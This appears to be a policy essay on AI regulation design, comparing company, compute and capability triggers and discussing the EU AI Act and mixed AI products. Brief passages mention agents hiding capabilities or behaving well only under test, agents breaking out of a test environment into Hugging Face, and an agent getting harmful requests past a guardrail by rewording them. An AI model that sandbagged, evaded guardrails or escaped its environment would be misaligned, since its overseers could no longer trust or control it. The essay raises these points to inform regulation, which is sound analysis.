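In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder to prevent dangerous releases.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a tougher plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could intervene during training, earlier than under MONITOR, where approval comes after a company has already paid for the model. Amodei opposes a general pause.

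### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company itself the trigger for regulation. They argue that methods of building AI change quickly, while the large developers stay identifiable. The past three years support this fairly well. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the leading developers in 2023 and still are. Since then, reasoning models and distillation have changed how capable a model can be for a given amount of training compute.

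A rule for companies also avoids some questions about what counts as a model. If a developer replaced one large model with 50 small ones that pass work to each other, a compute threshold for each model might exempt all 50. A rule for large developers would still apply, and could cover how the models work together, the security of their weights and their use inside the company.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act add that large research budgets are a good way to identify the companies that need watching. In a statement from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, one supporter says this approach leaves smaller innovators free to build new technologies instead of dealing with red tape.

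The July bill only partly follows Ball and Ramakrishnan, because it covers a company only once that company has trained a model above the compute threshold. Even then, the company's safety framework has to cover only its frontier models. A very large developer could distill one of them into a small, nearly as capable model that the framework wouldn't have to cover. A rule that applied to everything the company built would close this gap.

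### Small firms and split companies

A company-based law can miss dangerous models built by small companies. DeepSeek-R1 took about a thirtieth of the compute that the FRONTIER Act requires for coverage, yet reportedly matched o1. An American start-up that repeated this would have no obligations under the bill. A company-based law therefore needs a second trigger for unusually capable models from small developers, like the European Commission's power to designate a model below the EU's threshold.

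The bill's revenue requirement makes the problem worse. Both upper tiers require high revenue as well as high spending, so a research company could spend $20 billion over three years on a model it used only in-house, sell nothing, and stay out of both. Spending is a better guide to what a company can build than revenue, which mostly shows whether it can afford a compliance department.

A developer that spent $1.6 billion over three years might also split into two firms spending $800 million each, so that neither reached $1 billion alone. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by adding affiliates' spending together. But the July text defines affiliates as companies that control one another, or share an owner, *through an intermediary*. Read literally, that leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. This is probably a drafting slip, and a court might well read past it, but leaving it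 in would risk a serious loophole. Two firms with no common owner are even harder to cover, because one could fund the other's research and buy its models under a long contract without controlling it.

The cost to large companies with safer products matters more to the choice between designs. A very large developer that stopped building agents and sold only a predictor such as Scientist AI would still need the same framework, audits and assessment. It would save money on compliance only if the predictor were easier to assess.

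### Using capability as the trigger

A law could cover any model that shows a dangerous ability, regardless of training compute or company size. For example, regulators might test whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and regulate every model that can. This would cover distilled models and models from start-ups, and developers couldn't avoid the law just by changing how they train a model.

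The test result would depend heavily on how hard the testers tried. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts and the law covers models that succeed at least half the time. The law would not cover this model if it were allowed only one attempt. If it were allowed 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%, so the law would cover it if a user could tell which attempt had worked. A better scaffold would also raise the score. Regulators would therefore have to specify the scaffold and the amount of inference compute, which would bring parts of the design back into a rule meant to ignore design. The tests also require a finished model, and a capable agent might hide what it can do.

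Many of the tests have not been invented yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized a federal framework proposed by OpenAI because its severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits rely on methods "that do not yet exist". The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* uses the same fact to defend private verifiers, arguing that if nobody yet knows the right tests, the government should set the goal and let licensed organizations develop ways to measure it.

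Under the July FRONTIER Act, each organization seeking a licence to verify models would propose its own benchmarks and methods and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. It could also lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it.

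### Whether these rules are neutral in effect

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk already treats designs differently. It covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways:

- the model helps someone make or release a weapon, with help that isn't publicly available;
- the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
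- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

A system that only answers questions can give the first kind of help as easily as an agent can, but it has much less opportunity to do the other two, so its developer should find the assessment easier. An agent that waits for approval would also have an advantage over one that acts alone, because the second item applies only when there is no meaningful oversight. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule similarly favors models that take no actions, because it covers unintended actions.

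Another part of the FRONTIER Act could favor agents, because it treats a model's risk as acceptable when the model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Suppose an agent is worth $100 billion to the public and has a 2% chance of causing a $2 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $40 billion, so the agent passes. A predictor worth $1 billion, with a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe, has an expected loss of $2 billion and fails. The test would allow the product with 20 times the risk because its benefits are so much larger. That may be defensible as economics, but in such cases the risk assessment would not steer companies toward predictors.

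Fixed approval costs per model can favor general models over collections of narrow ones. Suppose approval costs $10 million per model, and a company can earn $400 million a year from either one general model or ten specialists. Approval would cost $10 million for the general model and $100 million for the specialists, a quarter of their first year's revenue. A licensing law that covered both would encourage the company to build the general model, which is the opposite of what Aguirre wants. The July FRONTIER Act would create less of this incentive because it exempts narrow models altogether and requires a company to write only one framework, however many frontier models it builds. However, the exemption might let a very large model trained only on biological data escape the bill.

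Evaluators would probably also find some designs easier to approve. They can test an adviser by asking it questions, but an agent needs a realistic environment from which it can't escape, which makes testing more expensive and more dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test. Verifiers who could lose their licences over a bad decision would also have reason to be cautious with a model whose reasoning they couldn't follow. A machine-checked proof might reassure them about the property it covered, but a verifier approved to use only chatbot benchmarks might have no way to give credit for a proof. Unfamiliar designs could then face delays even when they were safer.

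There is no direct evidence yet of how large these effects would be. None of the three federal bills is law, and California doesn't make developers pass an evaluation. Outside audits may provide the first useful comparisons. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the auditors publish how long they spend on each system and what they find hard to assess, lawmakers could check whether agents cost more to evaluate than advisers.

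## Whether design-based rules survive when designs mix

For each of the nine cases, the table shows what brings a system under the rule and the easiest way for a developer to avoid that rule.

| Instrument | Trigger | Design favored | Can anyone check the trigger before training? | Cheapest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Training compute | Small or distilled models, and models that reason for longer | Yes | Distill a larger model, or run a small one for longer |
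| Ban on long-term planners | Training toward distant goals, with enough resources | Predictors, imitators, short-horizon agents | Partly, by inspecting what training will reward | Put a permitted predictor in a planning scaffold |
| Aguirre's tiers and liability | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together, or compute | Narrow or passive tools | Compute yes, the rest only roughly | For liability, stay within the compute safe harbor |
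| Liability for agents | Harm | Advisers, whose users make the decisions | No | Run the agent through a company with few assets |
| Licensing by autonomy | Whether a person must supervise | Supervised assistance | No, because instructions can change later | Tell the user to supervise |
| Exemption for medical software | Whether a clinician can review the advice | Software that shows its sources | No, it depends on the finished product | Add documentation and keep the same model |
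| Government purchasing terms | Sale to an agency | Agents with logs, their own identity and replaceable parts | No, agencies look at the finished product | Get a waiver |
| Limits on hidden reasoning | Opaque serial depth | Models that write out their reasoning | Yes | Stay under the limit while training makes the text harder to follow |
| Bills on powerful models and companies | Compute and company size | Narrow models | Yes | Distill a covered model into a small one |

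An inspector can work out training compute, serial depth and company size from plans and accounts, but can't use them to tell an agent from an adviser. That distinction depends on facts such as who approves each action, which become clear only once the product is assembled and in use. Most of the evasions in the last column also don't require a new kind of model, because developers change the label, the documents, the corporate structure or the software around the model instead. A rule aimed at a design therefore depends heavily on which part of a product the law treats as "the system", and many products now contain several designs.

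### A question-answerer inside a scaffold

Suppose a software company rents access to a language model and builds a scaffold that lets the model manage a shop's stock, and the resulting product orders 4,000 umbrellas. The scaffold sends the model the shop's goal and a list of commands, such as "check sales" and "place order". The model outputs a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished.

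A rule could bind the model's maker, the software company that assembled the product, or the shop that used it. The maker can train the model to be cautious but doesn't know that the "place order" command exists. The shop set the goal and may have switched off approvals. The software company chose the commands and could have capped the size of an order. It could probably fix the problem most cheaply, since one cap would protect every shop that buys the product.

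The EU's AI Act puts little pressure on the assembler here. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may take on the duties of the model's provider, and the indicative test is whether the modification uses a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. A scaffold uses no training compute, so its builder doesn't meet this test, however much autonomy the scaffold adds. The builder does become the provider of a new AI system, but the heavy duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, which don't include ordering umbrellas.

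Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, conclude that agents fit neither of the Act's main categories. An agent is a complete system rather than a model, but it can be just as general. The same agent might draft emails and then rank job applicants, so its legal duties could change with the task. The Act does mention "general-purpose AI systems" but attaches few duties to them. It also places most of the burden on providers, although the organization that deploys an agent often controls its goals, permissions and surroundings.

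*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) describes an American product law doctrine for suppliers of parts. The supplier is liable if the part itself is defective, if integration makes it defective, or if the supplier participates substantially in the integration. Wang and Barocas doubt that courts can apply this doctrine to adapted AI models, because nobody can separate an adapted model into its original parts. That seems right for fine-tuning, which changes the model's internal numbers. But a scaffold leaves the model intact, so with good logs an expert could replay the exchange and see whether the model or the scaffold went wrong.

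### A language model with a solver

A hospital could combine a language model with a symbolic solver to plan nurses' shifts. Staff describe what they need in ordinary language, for example that nobody should work two nights in a row. The model turns each request into a formal constraint. The solver then finds a rota that satisfies every constraint, or proves that none exists.

The solver's guarantee covers only the constraints it receives. Suppose there are 20 constraints, and the model translates each correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Nearly one rota in five would then follow at least one wrong rule, even though the solver works correctly.

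A rule that rewarded "verifiable" systems would have to specify whether adding a solver is enough to qualify. A better rule would require whoever assembles the system to show the constraints in plain language and ask a nurse manager to confirm them. This would require nothing of the model's maker, and the hospital could replace the model without losing the guarantee. The AI Act offers no reward either way. Meyers and colleagues point out that its definition of an AI system doesn't depend on whether the system infers from logic, labelled data or trial and error.

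Compute thresholds don't count compute used at inference, and proof checkers also make this omission more serious. A weak model can attempt a proof hundreds of times, and the checker will identify any attempt that works.

### A predictor that supervises an agent

A predictor such as Scientist AI can serve as a guardrail that blocks an agent's riskiest actions. The predictor takes no actions of its own, but the combined product is an agent.

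In the introduction's example, an agent was worth 100 to its developer and caused expected harm of 30. Suppose a guardrail costs 10 and cuts the harm to 8. Under strict liability, the developer's payoff rises from 70 to 82, so it adds the guardrail. Under a negligence rule and a licence that costs 25 per agent, the guardrail lowers the payoff from 75 to 65. The developer would leave it out unless a court treated the omission as careless or the licence required a guardrail. A flat burden on agents can discourage a combination that makes agents safer.

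Lawmakers could charge less for agents with guardrails, but testing the guardrail predictor alone wouldn't tell them how large a discount to give. Suppose the predictor misses one harmful request in 1,000. If the agent can reword and resubmit blocked requests, and each attempt is independent, it has an even chance of getting one through within about 700 attempts. The assembler can prevent this by stopping the agent after three refusals. The two models may also share blind spots if their developers built both from the same base model. These weaknesses arise from combining the models, so a regulator would have to test the assembled product and hold the assembler responsible for it.

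Faults can still pass from one company to another. Meyers and colleagues report that makers of general-purpose models below the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold have no specific duty to report serious incidents. These makers also don't have to warn the companies that build on their models, and those companies don't have to tell the model's maker about incidents. If a flaw in a small model caused the umbrella order, other shops' suppliers might never hear about it. Meyers and colleagues propose that every company in the chain share the information others need to deal with an incident. This would help after a fault appears, but someone still has to install the cap on orders beforehand. They accept that it can be useful to make one company mainly responsible before release.

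### The case for neutral rules

A law that ignores how a product works doesn't have to classify its parts, so mixed designs are a good argument for technology neutrality. Meyers and colleagues find three aims behind the principle:

- products that do the same job should face the same rules;
- a law should survive technical change without constant rewriting;
- customers, and not officials, should decide which technology succeeds.

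All of these lead to similar drafting advice, that a law should define things by their function, specify results and leave the details to a regulator. The paper applies the same reasoning to companies' roles, since a law that assumes a fixed chain from model maker to system provider to user also favors some designs. Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell AI, supported the project. That is a reason for some caution, although the argument doesn't depend on who paid for it.

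Design rules also encourage evasion. Wang and Barocas give the example of European law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, which uses chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes in plants. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. AI developers could similarly use distillation to evade a compute threshold, though nobody has shown that any have done so.

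A neutral trigger can also miss some risks. Meyers and colleagues suggest the number of users as an alternative to training compute, because it is easier to measure and harder to manipulate. It would work fairly well for harms that grow with a product's popularity, such as bad financial advice. But it would miss a powerful model that a company used only in-house, and a few people seeking help with a pathogen would barely change the count.

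### Assumptions inside neutral rules

A rule can assume a technology without naming it. Australia's road rules forbid vehicles from making unnecessary noise, which made sense when the worry was loud engines. But pedestrians may not hear electric cars coming, so these cars now need to make a minimum level of noise for safety.

In *Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law*, Birnhack looked for such assumptions in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The directive turned out to be more neutral than one might expect of a text with roots in the early 1970s, but it still reflected a particular picture of technology. Birnhack concluded that purely neutral legislation is largely a myth.

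European telecoms law shows how much such an assumption can matter. In 2002, the EU defined an electronic communications service as one that consists wholly or mainly in conveying signals over a network. The drafters had the traditional telephone company in mind, though the wording sounded neutral. Meyers and colleagues recount that internet calling services such as Skype fell outside the definition because they ran over networks that other companies operated. Some duties applied only to the telephone companies, even though customers used both services to talk to each other.

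The AI Act has a similar problem with agents. It requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, which presumes that there is a correct answer to compare their output with. There usually is one when a system reads X-rays, but not when an agent negotiates a lower rent, and the agent might get its user a better deal by lying.

Politicians and lobbyists have also used neutrality in opposite ways. France, Germany and Italy invoked it to oppose special duties for general-purpose models, although a law built around fixed uses had few rules that could apply to a model with no fixed use. Grady, of the think tank ITIF, asked lawmakers to limit the Act's definition of AI to specific approaches that create significant challenges, to avoid penalizing technologies that pose no new risks. That would have made the law less neutral between kinds of AI, but it would have treated simple AI more like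 ordinary software.

### When nobody can test the result in advance

Neutral rules usually rely on performance standards, which need tests. Testing a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay is straightforward. The lender holds back 10,000 old loans from training, uses the model to predict each outcome, and compares the predictions with what happened. An inspector who repeated the test with the same data would get the same result, and the test covers the only job the model does.

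Wang and Barocas argue that generative AI, which learns general patterns from huge amounts of material rather than training for one task, lacks all of these advantages. No list of correct answers covers everything people might ask of it. Benchmark scores can be a poor guide to real work, and a customer can change the model's behavior after the test through prompts or further training. They criticize California's vetoed SB 1047 because it would have required developers to judge a model's capacity for critical harm before anyone knew how people would use it.

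They also doubt that one rule can suit both predictive and generative systems. Predictive systems mostly help someone make a decision about a person, so the same duties to explain decisions and avoid discrimination make sense in hiring, lending and renting. A generative model might write children's stories, legal documents or computer code, whose risks have little in common. A single rule for all of these would have to rely on technical features such as compute, which are poor guides to any particular harm. This argument is based on how the systems work, not on measurements of how often tests fail, but the difficulty of testing agents safely gives it a good deal of support.

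Separate rules for predictive and generative AI would also have trouble with mixed designs. Under Wang and Barocas's definition, a language model fine-tuned for prediction is still generative. A guardrail that only outputs a probability of harm could therefore fall under the generative rule, even though an inspector could test it against known outcomes, much as a lender tests a credit model. Classifying each part by the test available for it would make more sense.

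They recommend regulating uses and consequences in general, and using technical triggers only when three conditions hold: neutral regulation is demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

The case for Cohen's ban on long-term planners is strong on the first condition, since a capable agent may recognize a test and behave well until release. People disagree much more about how plausible the catastrophe is and whether the ban would be worth losing the products it ruled out. The case for limiting hidden reasoning is weaker on attribution, because training can make reasoning unreadable without any change of architecture, and DiffusionGemma stayed about as easy to monitor as an ordinary model. The dispute over whether companies should promise a design or a test result also depends on how much people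 trust the tests.

A mixed product can need both performance and design standards. For the hospital, a regulator could require every rota to satisfy the constraints the manager approved, regardless of how the software found it. If testers can't safely provoke an agent's worst behavior, the regulator might have to specify parts of the agent's design, such as a spending cap or a separate guardrail.

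### Keeping the rules current

Both kinds of rule need updating, and the AI Act provides several ways to do it. The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, although the European Parliament or national governments can object. The Commission must also consider every year whether to amend the lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices. Under *Article 51* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it can also designate individual models, for example after an alert from a scientific panel.

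A rule with an expiry date lapses unless somebody renews it. The White House's guidance on language models, for example, expires after two years. Expiry dates are useful for design rules that may become outdated, but a deadlocked legislature could let a good rule lapse, and a developer might wait for a short-lived one to end.

The record so far is mixed.

| Change | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
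| EU telecoms definition that missed Skype | Adoption in 2002 | New telecoms code in 2018 | 16 years |
| First European standard for high-risk AI | Request in May 2023 | Publication in October 2026 | 3 years and 5 months |
| First amendment of the AI Act | Proposal in November 2025 | Entry into force in July 2026 | 8 months |
| New EU compute threshold | Plans reported in July 2025 | None yet | Over 16 months |

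By the time the EU replaced the telecoms definition, traditional telephony had declined so far that the argument mattered much less. The EU amended the AI Act much faster. The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before many high-risk duties were due to begin, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). But it mainly gave companies more time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", though the amendment did add some prohibited practices.

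Late standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have published one standard, on companies' quality management, and are still developing the others. Leaving technical detail to standards bodies keeps a statute neutral, but here it also left companies without a recognized way to show that they complied.

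The compute threshold should be the easiest part of the Act to update. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission planned to brief governments that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. In October, the Commission's research arm published six studies on general-purpose models, including one on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarizes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but set aside work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Meyers and colleagues hoped those criteria would gradually make the threshold less important.

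OpenAI released o1 about two months after the EU published the AI Act in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, o3 and GPT-5 all came out before the first amendment took effect. Training methods also improve between releases. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP from 2023 would have to fall between 27-fold (to about 4 × 10^23) and 216,000-fold by 2026 to cover the same capabilities. France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold, so a faster procedure wouldn't have settled what the new number should be.

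Frequent changes also have drawbacks. Larsson, Hildén and Söderlund (2025), in *Implications of Regulating a Moving Target*, find that the Act's flexible mechanisms make it less predictable and shift power to the Commission and standards bodies. *LLMs meet the AI Act* warns against revising the law too often. Regular review has at least started. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the EU's AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum in November on technical developments, including the automation of AI research.

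### Locking in a design

If lawmakers favor one design, companies train engineers for it, auditors learn to test it, and firms that sell it lobby to keep the rule. The design may later prove worse than another. Suppose a law required written reasoning, and researchers then found a reliable way to read a model's internal states. The law would keep out models that were more efficient and easier to supervise. Meyers and colleagues point to smartphones, where the iPhone's design displaced the BlackBerry's. The law didn't prevent this because it had not required the BlackBerry's design.

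The usual reply is that waiting also locks in whichever design sells best. A government can still steer a technology early on, when it knows little about its effects, but by the time it knows more, businesses and customers have come to depend on what they already use. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose a rule has a 70% chance of being right. If it is right, it brings a benefit of 10 a year for 20 years. If it is wrong, it costs 10 a year until the government repeals it. After two years, everyone will know whether the rule is right. The government can act now, or wait two years and act only if the rule turns out to be right. The table gives the expected benefit.

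| | Repeal takes 1 year | Repeal takes 16 years |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 131 | 86 |
| Wait, and the rule can still work later | 126 | 126 |
| Wait, with a 50% chance that it can still work | 63 | 63 |

If a rule can be repealed quickly, acting now is slightly better than waiting, even if the market stays easy to change. If repeal would be as slow as the telecoms revision, waiting is better unless it makes the market much harder to change later. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the comparison suggests that the decision depends on how quickly a particular rule could be withdrawn and how hard it would be to reverse the market's choice.

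Some market choices are much easier to reverse than others. A company can redesign an approval screen in a week. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, thinks society's dependence on AI is hard to reverse and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible. Delaying rules about which models developers may train or publish is therefore riskier than delaying rules about the design of approval screens.

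Rules also differ in how easily they can be changed. The White House replaced its memorandum on buying AI after about six months, while changing a treaty would require the agreement of many governments. A requirement to use a particular kind of guardrail would be easier to correct in a purchasing contract or a delegated act than in a statute. The statute could instead define who is responsible for the assembled product, since that is less likely to change when engineers replace the parts.
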